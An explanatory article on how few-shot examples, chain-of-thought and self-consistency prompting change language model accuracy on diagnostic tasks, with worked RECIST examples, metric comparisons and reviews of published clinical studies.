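# How few-shot examples, chain-of-thought and self-consistency change the accuracy of language models on diagnostic tasks

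## Diagnostic tasks, the four ways of prompting and how accuracy is compared

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of writing to continue text. It can answer questions, summarise documents or suggest what is wrong when given a description of a problem. Researchers test this last ability on diagnostic tasks, in which the model reads a specialist case, such as a patient's history, a radiology report or the error log of a faulty server, and assigns a label or names the cause.

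The prompt is the text given to the model, which includes the case and an instruction about how to answer. Changing the instruction alone can change accuracy. *Large language models for disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which asking for the "primary diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" cut accuracy on cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) by 10.6%.

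The baseline is the direct prompt, which contains no examples and asks only for the answer. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the new case. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Self-consistency samples several separate reasoned answers to the same case and takes the most common final answer. In the literature up to July 2024 that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, 194 diagnostic studies prompted without examples, 37 used CoT, 35 used few-shot prompts and 4 used self-consistency.

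### Three kinds of diagnostic task

The easiest task to score is choosing one label from a fixed set, such as four grades of tumour response or a list of replaceable hardware parts. A program can check each answer by matching it against the reference, and because the labels recur across cases, an experimenter can also measure how well the model does on each label.

In multiple-choice exams, the options change with every question. Option C may be lupus in one and pneumonia in the next, so a score for "C" would be meaningless. Listing the options also makes the questions easier. A model may pick out a rare disease from a list of five that it would never have named without the list, and random guessing gets about a fifth of such questions right.

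When a model has to name a diagnosis freely, it loses that help, and scoring becomes much harder. "Heart attack" matches "acute myocardial infarction", but opinions differ on whether "pneumonia" is acceptable when the reference answer is "pneumococcal pneumonia". Many studies let the model give a ranked list and count the case as solved if the true diagnosis is in the first *k* entries. The share of cases solved this way is top-*k* accuracy, and a top-10 score from one paper is not comparable with a top-1 score from another. Where string matching fails, a clinician or a second language model judges the answer. Zhou and colleagues counted 266 studies that used automatic measures, 112 that used human evaluation and 20 that used a model as judge.

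### A worked case: tumour response

Oncologists judge a cancer treatment partly by measuring tumours on successive scans, and the standard rulebook for this is RECIST 1.1, the Response Evaluation Criteria in Solid Tumours. The radiologist picks up to five target lesions, at most two in any organ, and adds up their diameters. EORTC's *RECIST 1.1 guidelines for solid tumors*, a page from the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer, gives four categories:

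- Complete response (CR): all target lesions have disappeared.
- Partial response (PR): the sum has fallen by at least 30% from baseline, the scan before treatment.
- Progressive disease (PD): the sum has risen by at least 20%, and by at least 5 mm, from the smallest sum on record, or a new lesion has appeared.
- Stable disease (SD): neither PR nor PD.

The abstract of the guideline, *New response evaluation criteria in solid tumours*, explains that the 5 mm minimum guards against false alarms when the total is very small. For example, a rise from 20 mm to 24 mm is a 20% increase, but the 4 mm change is below the minimum.

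Shrinkage and growth are measured from different starting points, which are easy to confuse. The guideline's sentence on stable disease named only the smallest sum as the reference, and EORTC has since published a correction on how to read it.

A patient's lesion sum might be 80 mm at baseline, 50 mm at its smallest and 62 mm today, with no new lesions. The criteria require growth to be measured from the smallest sum, so the increase is 12 mm, or 24%. That passes both thresholds, and the right label is progressive disease, even though the tumours are smaller than when treatment began. Measured from baseline, the sum is down 18 mm, or 22.5%, which is short of the 30% needed for a partial response, so the disease would wrongly look stable. *Modification of RECIST 1.1 criteria for assessing response in breast tumours* gives a more extreme example of progression, a tumour that vanished by six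 months and had partly regrown by twelve. But regrowth does not always count as progression. In EORTC's example, the sum falls from 165 mm to 63 mm and then rises to 65 mm, and the patient still has a partial response.

### The same case under four prompts

A direct prompt for this patient would give the three sums and add something like "Reply with CR, PR, SD or PD and nothing else." In *Automated RECIST tumor response classification through prompt-guided large language models*, Mergen, Busch and colleagues (2026) used similar wording on real reports.

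What happens next depends on how the model writes. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, about four characters on average. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. Sampling temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Above 0 it draws at random according to the probabilities, and a higher temperature flattens them, so that unlikely tokens come up more often. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives SD a probability of 60% and PD 40%. Then it answers wrongly on 60% of runs. At temperature 0.5 the figure is 69%, and at 0 it is wrong practically every time. (Only practically: Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* warns that a little variation remains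 even at 0.)

With the direct prompt, the model gives the label first, so it must do any arithmetic on 80, 50 and 62 internally before it produces any text.

A few-shot prompt puts solved cases in front of this one, for example:

> Baseline 100 mm, smallest 60 mm, now 61 mm: PR
> Baseline 40 mm, smallest 40 mm, now 52 mm: PD
> Baseline 90 mm, smallest 84 mm, now 86 mm: SD

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made few-shot prompting famous with GPT-3. The examples are part of the text the model continues, and they don't change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They show the format of the answer and may also show the rule. The three examples here also fit a wrong rule. Someone who compared every sum with baseline would get all three right but would still call the new patient stable. Adding an example in which the tumour shrinks and then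 regrows (70 mm, 40 mm, 55 mm: PD) would show that comparing with baseline is wrong.

A CoT prompt asks for the reasoning first and the label on the last line. The model might write that the smallest sum was 50 mm, that 62 minus 50 is 12 mm, that 12 divided by 50 is 24%, and that both limits are exceeded, so the label is PD. The model computes each token from the text before it, so having written 24% could change its answer from SD to PD. But if it starts by comparing 62 mm with 80 mm, it can do the arithmetic correctly, find a fall of 22.5% and still answer SD.

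The order matters. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried a version in which the reasoning came after the answer, on school mathematics problems, and it did about as well as no reasoning at all. Their CoT prompts were also few-shot prompts, with the reasoning written out in each example. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the examples and simply added "Let's think step by step". They tested the combinations on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, with one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models:

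| Accuracy on MultiArith | No examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 17.7% | 33.8% |
| Reasoning first | 78.7% | 93.0% |

These are arithmetic scores from a 2022 model, so they are no reason to expect equally large gains in diagnosis. They do show that including examples and asking for reasoning are separate choices. The term "zero-shot" can obscure this because it means only that the prompt has no solved examples, which is true of both cells in the left-hand column. A reported "zero-shot" score may therefore come from a direct prompt or from one that asked for reasoning, and the reader has to check which.

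Reasoned answers require an extra step, answer extraction, to turn the model's text into a label that can be scored. Kojima and colleagues gave the reasoning back to the model with a second prompt ("Therefore, among A through E, the answer is") and took the first capital letter in its output.

Self-consistency runs the CoT prompt several times at a temperature above 0, so that the chains of reasoning differ. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, drew 40 samples per question, mostly at a temperature of 0.7, discarded the reasoning and took a majority vote over the final answers. They hypothesized that correct chains tend to agree on the answer more than faulty ones do. Five samples for our patient might give PD, SD, PD, PD and SD, so the answer would be PD. If the model usually measures from baseline, though, the vote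 will come out as SD. Votes are easy to count with four labels, but with freely named diagnoses someone must first decide which names refer to the same diagnosis.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The effects of the four prompts vary between models because developers trained the models to respond to prompts in different ways.

A base model has learned only to continue text. Given a bare case report, it may well continue the report, so solved examples are a good way to indicate that a label should come next. The original GPT-3 was a base model. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests and suitable replies, so it normally answers when asked and sticks to a format. A reasoning model has been trained to reason at length before answering, whether or not it is prompted to.

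*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one way to make a reasoning model. The researchers gave a base model problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics, coding and logic. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and a program scored them, chiefly on whether the final answer was correct. Training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The researchers did not show this first version, R1-Zero, how to reason, but its replies grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens and began to include re-checking and changes of approach. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

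"Reply with the label and nothing else" restricts what a reasoning model shows in its answer, but the model may have written a page of calculation beforehand, which makes prompts harder to compare. With OpenAI's models, users pay for the reasoning tokens but cannot read them, according to the company's guide *Reasoning models*, which is written around GPT-5.5. They can set the reasoning effort, on a scale that runs from "none" to "xhigh" on some models. GPT-5.5 defaults to "medium", so a direct prompt at the default setting does not test the model without reasoning. The guide lists classification among the common uses for "none", and that setting is probably enough for sorting emails. The RECIST case is formally classification too, but it requires a subtraction, a division and the right choice of reference, so "none" may not be enough.

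Some developers release the types separately. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents an openly documented family with a Base model, an Instruct model tuned for short, direct replies and a Think model that reasons first, which makes the types easy to compare. Other developers put two modes into one model. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how switching thinking off in the Qwen3 models inserts an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, after which the model has learned to answer directly. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that, even with thinking switched off, hybrid models of this sort gave longer answers than a purely instruction-tuned model and still used some of the reflective words typical of reasoning.

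### Measures of accuracy

Accuracy is the share of cases that get the right label. It is the most common measure, but it can mislead badly when one label dominates. If 10 of 100 patients have progressive disease and 90 have stable disease, a model that answers "stable" every time has an accuracy of 90% but misses every patient with progressive disease.

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of progressive cases that the model labels progressive. Specificity is the share of the other cases that it does not label progressive. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. With more than two labels, it is the average recall across labels.

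Macro-F1 also takes false alarms into account. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels, so a rare label weighs as much as a common one. Here is the useless model next to one that catches 8 of the 10 progressions at the price of 12 false alarms:

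| | Always "stable" | Catches 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| Sensitivity for progression | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 87% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 83% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

Accuracy ranks them in the wrong order for almost any clinical purpose. The other measures, however, depend heavily on few cases. If a test set has only six cases labelled "complete response", changing the answer for one of them moves the recall for that label by about 17 percentage points. Papers also report micro-F1, which pools the counts over all labels before computing F1. It equals accuracy when every case gets exactly one label, but the two can differ if some replies contain no readable label.

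### Comparing two prompts on the same cases

Suppose a model diagnoses 70 of 100 cases correctly with a direct prompt and 77 with a CoT prompt. The CoT prompt may be better, or the difference on these 100 cases may be due to chance.

Both prompts saw the same cases, so the natural approach is a paired comparison. Most of the cases carry no information about which prompt is better, because both got them right or both got them wrong:

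| | CoT right | CoT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct right | 65 | 5 |
| Direct wrong | 12 | 18 |

The McNemar test uses only the 17 cases on which the prompts disagree. The new prompt fixed 12 errors and made 5 new ones. If the two prompts were equally good, each of these cases would be equally likely to favor either one, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is therefore the chance that 17 tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 5, in either direction. There are 131,072 possible sequences of 17 tosses, and 9,402 of them have five heads or fewer. Doubling that to cover both directions gives a p-value of 18,804 / 131,072, or about 0.14. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the 7-point gain is not statistically significant.

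The same 7-point gain can produce very different p-values. If the new prompt had fixed 7 errors and introduced no new ones, the p-value would be about 0.016. If it had fixed 30 and introduced 23, the p-value would be about 0.41. Readers cannot distinguish these cases when a paper reports only "70% versus 77%".

One hundred cases are too few to detect a difference of this size reliably, so a p-value of 0.14 also doesn't show that the prompts are equally good. With 300 cases and the same proportions (36 errors fixed and 15 new ones made), the gain is still 7 points, but the p-value drops to about 0.005.

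## Few-shot examples and written criteria

Some prompts give the model information it can use to choose a label, such as solved examples, diagnostic criteria or a passage from a guideline. Other methods, such as adding "Let's think step by step" or running one prompt five times and taking a vote, add no medical information and only change how the model produces its answer. If solved examples raise a score, they may have supplied information about the task that the model lacked. A gain from a bare request for reasoning means that the necessary information was already in the model's weights or the case description, but the model didn't use it when asked for the answer directly.

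Many published prompts list the criteria and also ask the model to work through them. If such a prompt scores better, the improvement could come from the criteria, the instruction to work through them, or both.

### What solved examples convey

When a prompt repeats a regular pattern (case, label, case, label), a model is more likely to continue it. The pattern most easily conveys the allowed labels and the output format. After three lines ending in PR, PD and SD, a model is unlikely to write "the cancer has probably grown". But a sentence of instructions can usually do the same, at least with instruction-tuned models, and uses far fewer tokens.

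Examples also show what a typical input looks like, which may matter if the cases are unlike the model's training text. Ford, Pevy and colleagues (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence diagnose seizures based on patients' descriptions?*, tested GPT-4 on transcripts of people describing their seizures aloud. They suspected that these transcripts were unlike GPT-4's training text, where the accounts of seizures were probably written, for example on online forums.

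Examples can show where one category ends and the next begins, but only if some of them lie near the boundary, like the regrown tumour in the RECIST prompt. If a disease has a written definition, quoting it may work better. A neurologist's sense of which stories sound like epilepsy is harder to write down, so examples are more useful there.

Examples can also give a false impression of how common each label is. A prompt with one sick and one healthy patient suggests that half of all patients are sick. Suppose the true figure is 10%, and a particular patient's findings raise the chance of disease to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Someone who believed that half of all patients were sick would start from odds of 1 to 1 instead of 1 to 9, so their final odds would also be nine times too high, at 9 to 4. That is a 69% chance of disease, which would change the label from healthy to sick. Language models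 don't necessarily do this calculation, and only an experiment can show how far a given set of examples shifts their answers.

### Balanced examples for a rare disease

Here is what such a shift could do to the scores. In a hypothetical test, 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. Adding an equal number of sick and healthy examples to the prompt makes the model readier to answer "sick":

| | No examples | Balanced examples |
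|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 85% |
| Sick patients found | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms | 45 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.5% | 87.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The examples lower accuracy but raise balanced accuracy, so whether they appear to help depends on which metric a paper reports. People often choose macro-F1 to keep rare labels from being overlooked, but like accuracy, it falls here, because precision for the disease drops from 61% to 40%.

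With the examples, the model found 20 more sick patients but raised 90 more false alarms, or 4.5 for each additional patient found. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the disease is deadly and the follow-up is a blood test, but probably not if the follow-up is a brain biopsy.

These changes in sensitivity and specificity raise accuracy only if more than a third of the patients in the test set are sick. If half were sick, the same examples would raise accuracy from 82.5% to 87.5%.

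### Tests on seizures, rheumatology and brain scans

Ford and colleagues' experiment shows a similar trade on real patients. Their 41 participants had answered questions from a "virtual agent", a talking head of a doctor on a website. Sixteen had epilepsy and 25 had functional seizures, which can look much the same but have a different cause. The prompt asked GPT-4 for one of the two labels, followed by a rationale. The researchers then added one, two or three examples of each condition, picked at random from cases that three experienced neurologists had all diagnosed correctly. These are averages over three runs without examples and six runs for each few-shot prompt:

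| Examples of each condition | Recall, epilepsy | Recall, functional seizures | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 75% | 61% | 57% |
| 1 | 58% | 69% | 65% | 64% |
| 2 | 60% | 64% | 63% | 62% |
| 3 | 62% | 63% | 62% | 62% |
| Neurologists (no examples) | 71% | 72% | 72% | 71% |

Without examples, GPT-4 tended to diagnose functional seizures, and its 61% accuracy was the same as giving that diagnosis every time would achieve. One example of each condition made it much better at recognising epilepsy and somewhat worse at recognising functional seizures. Further examples continued this shift but didn't improve overall accuracy.

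The samples are small. Recall of 40% is about 6 of the 16 people with epilepsy, and 58% is about 9 of 15. The percentages fit only if the cases in the prompt were removed from the test. Since GPT-4 did well on the cases that all the neurologists got right, the few-shot test was probably slightly harder. None of the GPT-4 averages was significantly better than always choosing the more common label.

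Ford and colleagues also tried changes that added no information about seizures. They raised the temperature, switched to another name for functional seizures, dropped the request for a rationale, and told the model to be thorough and to match an experienced neurologist. Balanced accuracy stayed between 53% and 58%. This suggests that the examples supplied something that urging the model to do better could not, but the evidence is tentative because the study had so few patients.

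Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the accuracy of large language models and prompt engineering*, ran a larger test on 1,122 inpatient records from Peking University International Hospital, covering common and rare rheumatic autoimmune diseases as well as other conditions. They counted an answer as correct if the model's top prediction included the first final diagnosis in the record. At baseline, the four models scored between 81.8% and 82.9%. Few-shot prompting raised GPT-4o from 82.4% to 85.9% (p = 0.02), about 39 more correct diagnoses, and put it ahead of the other models. CoT prompting did not significantly improve accuracy.

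Four models and two prompting methods make eight comparisons with the baseline, and a strict correction for that many would require a p-value below about 0.006, not 0.02. But the 0.02 comes from a test that treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different patients, and a paired comparison would probably have given a smaller value. The gain is likely to be real but modest, and achieving it added about ¥4.54 to the cost of each correct diagnosis.

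The largest of these experiments used images. Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroVLM-Bench*, collected 29,538 brain scan images and held back a quarter of them for the final test. Models had to name the broad diagnosis (tumour, stroke, multiple sclerosis, other abnormality or normal) and also the subtype, such as the kind of tumour. The few-shot prompt contained 20 solved images, four for each broad diagnosis, and was the same for all nine models. The table gives macro-F1:

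| Model | Broad diagnosis, without → with examples | Subtype, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.537 → 0.578 | 0.223 → 0.241 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.564 → 0.612 | 0.259 → 0.284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.577 → 0.594 | 0.323 → 0.330 |
| GPT-4o | 0.517 → 0.595 | 0.198 → 0.169 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.561 → 0.580 | 0.234 → 0.212 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.454 → 0.520 | 0.226 → 0.251 |
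| MedGemma 1 4B | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.101 → 0.094 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.419 → 0.557 | 0.071 → 0.137 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 32B | 0.358 → 0.205 | 0.109 → 0.038 |

With examples, eight of the nine models improved on the broad diagnosis. Better formatting can't explain this, because at least 99.5% of every model's answers were already in the required format without examples. On the subtype, five models improved, mostly by a little, and four got worse. One plausible explanation is that four tumour examples can show at most four of the collection's eleven named kinds of tumour. The examples may also have made some models more likely to choose the kinds shown in the prompt.

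Whether examples helped GPT-5 Chat depended on the metric. When examples were added, its macro-F1 on the broad diagnosis rose from 0.561 to 0.580, but its micro-F1, which is close to plain accuracy here, fell from 0.740 to 0.712. The evidence for the fall is stronger, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap for macro-F1 but not for micro-F1. The frequencies in the prompt were misleading, since "other abnormality" made up a fifth of the examples but less than 1% of the images. Whether this caused the fall is unknown, because the experiment didn't test a prompt with realistic proportions.

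### How many examples, which ones and in what order

More examples do not reliably improve performance. Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026), in *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, tested Qwen2.5-32B with different numbers of examples on 1,975 sentences from chest X-ray reports. When the model had to decide whether a sentence compares the scan with an earlier one, F1 was 87.5% with no examples, 91.8% with three and 88.4% with five. When it had to decide whether a disease had improved, worsened or stayed the same, F1 was 86.2% with no examples, 86.4% with two and 86.2% with four. Wang and colleagues take the flat result to mean that the model relied on what it had already learned in training.

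All three examples in their prompt for the first task were labeled "yes", and accuracy still rose from 91.8% to 94.8%. So using examples with only one label doesn't always reduce accuracy, although the risk is easy to avoid.

Each example also makes every request longer and more expensive. In NeuroVLM-Bench, adding 20 example images raised the average cost of a GPT-4o answer from about half a cent to three cents. Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues chose four examples per diagnosis because earlier studies of medical images had found that most of the benefit came from the first five or so.

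The choice of examples in the prompt can matter more than their number. Ford and colleagues drew new examples for every run, and with two examples of each condition, GPT-4's recall for epilepsy ranged from 50% to 79% over six runs. Without examples, it stayed between 38% and 44%. If a paper tests only one random set of examples, its result may therefore be unusually high or low by chance.

The alternative is to choose examples by a rule. Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, compared four ways of choosing. Their participants had described the "Cookie Theft" picture, a drawing that clinicians use to test language, and nine models had to say from the transcript whether the speaker was cognitively impaired. The researchers turned each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate program computes so that texts with similar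 meanings get similar lists. They measured the similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. From each class they then took an equal number of examples in one of these ways:

- the transcripts most similar to the new patient's
- the transcripts least similar to it
- the transcripts closest to the average of their own class
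- transcripts picked at random.

Choosing examples by their similarity to the new patient requires a new search for every case. Prototypes are the transcripts closest to the class average, so they are typical of impaired or healthy speech and stay the same for every patient.

The researchers tried 2 to 12 examples on 50 people, kept the best number of examples for each model and method, and tested on 71 others. Prototypes gave the highest F1 in five of the nine models, including GPT-4o (0.81) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.79). The most similar transcripts were best in three, including Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.81), and random examples were best in MedAlpaca, a small medical model. On the 50 people, random examples were hardly better than none, and larger models stopped improving after about six examples.

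Only 35 people in the test were impaired, so one changed answer moves recall by almost 3 points. Whether prototypes or similar transcripts work better for a given model may therefore be due to chance. The poor results with the least similar transcripts are more convincing because they recur across most of the models.

Taherinezhad and colleagues always used equal numbers of impaired and healthy examples. That suited their test set, which had 35 impaired people and 36 unimpaired people. An equal split would suit general screening less well, because by their figure about 11% of older Americans have dementia, close to the 10% in the hypothetical test above.

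The order of the examples could also matter, because the model might tend to repeat the label of the last one, which is closest to the new case. Shuffling the same examples would test this, but Ford and colleagues didn't do so. Their prompt with one example of each condition always put epilepsy first and functional seizures second. A tendency to repeat the last label would have pushed GPT-4 towards functional seizures, but its answers moved towards epilepsy, so that tendency can't explain their result.

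### Written criteria

Criteria state a rule or a list of signs, without a solved case. Wang and colleagues tested a very simple kind, a list of words such as "stable", "still" and "again" that suggest a comparison with an earlier scan. Every prompt also included three solved examples. F1 was 80.1% with no such words, 76.6% with four, 91.8% with eight and 89.4% with twelve. The drop at four suggests that incomplete criteria can reduce accuracy, perhaps because the model treated the short list as exhaustive and rejected sentences it would otherwise have recognised.

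In *Real-world performance of open-source large language models in diabetes diagnosis*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that medical definitions are harder to apply. They used the discharge summaries of 11,329 patients at a Chinese hospital to compare a direct question, a prompt that referred to an authoritative standard, a prompt with an explicit list of criteria, and a CoT prompt, each in Chinese and English. They extracted the reference labels from the admission diagnosis by matching keywords, and hid that diagnosis from the models.

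The first task was to name the type of diabetes. Averaged over the models, the direct question had the highest macro-F1, so the added guidance did not help on average. The direct question also produced the best weighted F1, 0.951 with DeepSeek-V3. Weighted F1 gives common labels more weight, and 90.5% of these patients had type 2 diabetes, so the score mostly reflects performance on that type. The model assigned type 2 to 61% of the patients with gestational diabetes. On a subset with 46 patients of each type, the best F1 for any model and prompt was 0.774.

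The other two tasks have explicit definitions, and the models did much worse on them. A diagnosis of diabetic kidney disease requires raised albumin in the urine for over three months and no other kidney disease to explain it. The best F1 on this task was 0.570, from DeepSeek-R1 with the prompt that referred to a standard. Metabolic syndrome requires at least three of five findings, such as high blood pressure and a large waist. The best F1 there was 0.650, from DeepSeek-32B with the list of criteria. These scores are the best of many combinations of model, prompt and language, so they are weak evidence that either prompt is better in general.

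To find out what went wrong, Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write down the relevant measurements along with its answer. One of the two albumin measurements was missing in 64% of cases and the other in 59%. A definition in the prompt is of little use if the record doesn't contain the numbers it applies to. Even when the model found at least one of the measurements, it was wrong 27% of the time. For metabolic syndrome, it gave the wrong answer in half of the cases where it had itself counted three or more findings.

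Yang and colleagues attribute this to faulty reasoning, but the labels may be part of the cause. Everyone in the study had diabetes, which is one of the five findings, so two more were enough for a diagnosis of metabolic syndrome. A doctor treating such a patient may well not have written "metabolic syndrome" in the record, and a model that counted the findings correctly would then have been marked wrong.

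The apparent gains from added knowledge were much larger in Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *DiagnoLLM*. GPT-4o-mini had to decide from 28 measurements whether a patient had Alzheimer's disease. The direct prompt listed the measurements and asked for a label. The step-by-step prompt had the model summarise how each measurement was distributed in known patients and in healthy people, and then compare the new case with both groups. A third prompt added background knowledge, such as which genes have links to the disease. Xu and colleagues ran the comparison with 50 and with 100 training cases, and used the same 100 test cases throughout:

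| Accuracy | 50 training cases | 100 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50% | 48% |
| Step by step, with distributions | 77% | 70% |
| The same, with background knowledge | 90% | 74% |

The direct prompt did about as well as a coin toss. The step-by-step prompt did 22 to 27 points better, but it both added information and asked for reasoning, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The last row is a cleaner test of information because it keeps the request for steps and adds only background knowledge. This added 13 points in one column and 4 in the other, but with 100 test cases a 4-point difference could easily be chance. Oddly, the best prompt's score fell from 90% to 74% when it had more training cases to draw on.

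Separating the effect of the distributions from the effect of the request for reasoning would take four prompts, containing neither, only the distributions, only the request, or both. Kojima and colleagues' arithmetic experiment had a similar four-cell design. Xu and colleagues tested only the prompt with neither and the prompt with both.

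## Chain-of-thought prompting

Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer, partly because the model does more computation before answering. It does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out steps allows more computation before the label than a direct prompt does. The steps also store intermediate results that the model can use later. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compares this to doing mathematics with a notebook, which saves a person from holding every number in short-term memory.

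Written steps can also carry an early error through to the answer. If a model working on the RECIST case writes that the smallest sum was 60 mm instead of 50 mm, it will find growth of 2 mm, or about 3%, and answer "stable". That label would be wrong even though every step after the first was correct.

Such an error is more likely in a longer chain. If each step is right 95% of the time and a single error spoils the label, a chain of five steps gives the right label 77% of the time, ten steps 60% and twenty steps 36%. A direct answer that is right 70% of the time would be more accurate than the ten-step chain. Real chains lose less accuracy than this, because models sometimes correct themselves and some errors don't affect the label. Still, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that accuracy in its experiments rose with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then fell, and that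 more capable models did best with shorter chains.

A model can also invent facts while reasoning. If it mentions a fever that the patient never had, that fever becomes part of the text alongside the real findings. Reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct answer. In an example from *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), the medical model MedGemma correctly chose candidiasis when asked directly. With a CoT prompt, its reasoning stated that tuberculosis is rare in children, but it chose tuberculosis anyway. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense questions, reports a similar problem on some trick questions, although extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker intended.

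Reading the chain of thought doesn't always reveal what went wrong. *MamaReason* (2026) cites experiments in which models' explanations omitted factors that had influenced their answers.

### Three kinds of CoT prompt

In 2022, Wei and colleagues introduced few-shot chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, which includes reasoning in the prompt's solved examples. Kojima and colleagues introduced zero-shot CoT the same year, using a one-sentence request to think step by step. Medical researchers have since added templates that tell the model how to reason, for instance by listing possible diagnoses and ruling them out one by one.

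*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) prompted general models to work through the clinical evidence step by step, and medical models to do the same "as a board-certified physician". The second prompt adds a medical role but leaves the steps to the model, so it is still zero-shot CoT rather than a template.

The labels in papers don't always match these distinctions. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared "zero-shot" with "zero-shot CoT" on three sets of patient cases. The zero-shot prompt already told the model to write its reasoning between two tags before giving the diagnosis, and the CoT version added "Let's think step by step". Average accuracy changed by 1.5 points or less in five of the seven models, rose by 4.8 points in DeepSeek-R1 and fell by 2.2 points in GPT-5 mini. The experiment had no direct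 prompt, so these results show only the effect of asking for reasoning twice, and can't establish whether CoT makes little difference to diagnosis.

### Templates that imitate clinical reasoning

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test of such templates in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*. They took questions from the US medical licensing exam that ask for a diagnosis and removed the answer options, so the models had to name the disease. They developed the prompts on 95 questions and tested them on 518 others. At least two physicians graded each answer without knowing which prompt had produced it.

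The study used four templates besides a plain CoT prompt. The intuitive template had the model match symptoms and test results to the diseases they suggest, and the analytic template had it reason from the physiology. The differential template had it list possible diagnoses and narrow them down, while the Bayesian template had it start from a probability and update it with each finding.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
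|---|---|---|
| Direct | 31% | not reported |
| Plain CoT | 46% | 76% |
| Intuitive | 48% | 77% |
| Analytic | 40% | 78% |
| Differential | 38% | 78% |
| Bayesian | 42% | 72% |

The rise from 31% to 46% is large, but it can't be attributed to the request for reasoning alone. The CoT prompt also contained two solved cases, and for GPT-3.5 the researchers added self-consistency, so three things changed at once. The comparison between plain CoT and the templates is better controlled, because all of those prompts used the same two cases and the same voting.

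GPT-3.5 did significantly worse with the analytic and differential templates than with plain CoT. While developing the prompts, Savage and colleagues had similarly noticed that those asking for steps without specifying them worked better. Perhaps a weaker model has more opportunities to go wrong when it must first produce six candidate diagnoses or a chain of physiological reasoning. For GPT-4, none of the differences was significant. On 300 harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-4 scored 38% with plain CoT and 34% with the differential template, a difference that could also be due to chance (p = 0.09).

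A weakness of the Bayesian template is that the model has to make up the probabilities. In the first solved case, the chance of a fat embolism rises from 0.05% to 5%, then 10%, then 60%, with no source for any of the numbers. The second case ends with a 55% probability of a heart attack, but the diagnosis given is Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart that can follow a heart attack. That is probably a slip, but it's a poor example of probabilistic reasoning for a model to copy.

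Savage and colleagues hoped that such reasoning would help doctors judge whether to trust an answer. Two physicians checked 100 of GPT-4's differential diagnosis rationales and found false statements or faulty logic in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for correct answers. An error in the reasoning is therefore a useful warning, but about a third of the wrong answers came with reasoning that looked sound. The physicians did not see the questions, so they could not detect symptoms that GPT-4 had added to the case.

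A template that organised the facts, without prescribing a style of reasoning, did slightly better than plain CoT. *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities* (Sonoda, Kurokawa et al., 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*, with a zero-shot CoT prompt as the baseline. The structured prompt had two steps. The model first sorted the case into categories such as medical history, symptoms, laboratory results and imaging findings, and then reasoned towards a diagnosis.

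| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step right | 168 | 27 |
| Two-step wrong | 14 | 113 |

Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.6% with the two-step prompt, which fixed 27 errors and made 14 new ones. The paper reports a p-value of 0.042 from an approximate McNemar test, but the exact test gives 0.06, so the evidence is borderline. It is stronger for the top three diagnoses, where the prompt fixed 18 errors and made 5 new ones (exact p = 0.01).

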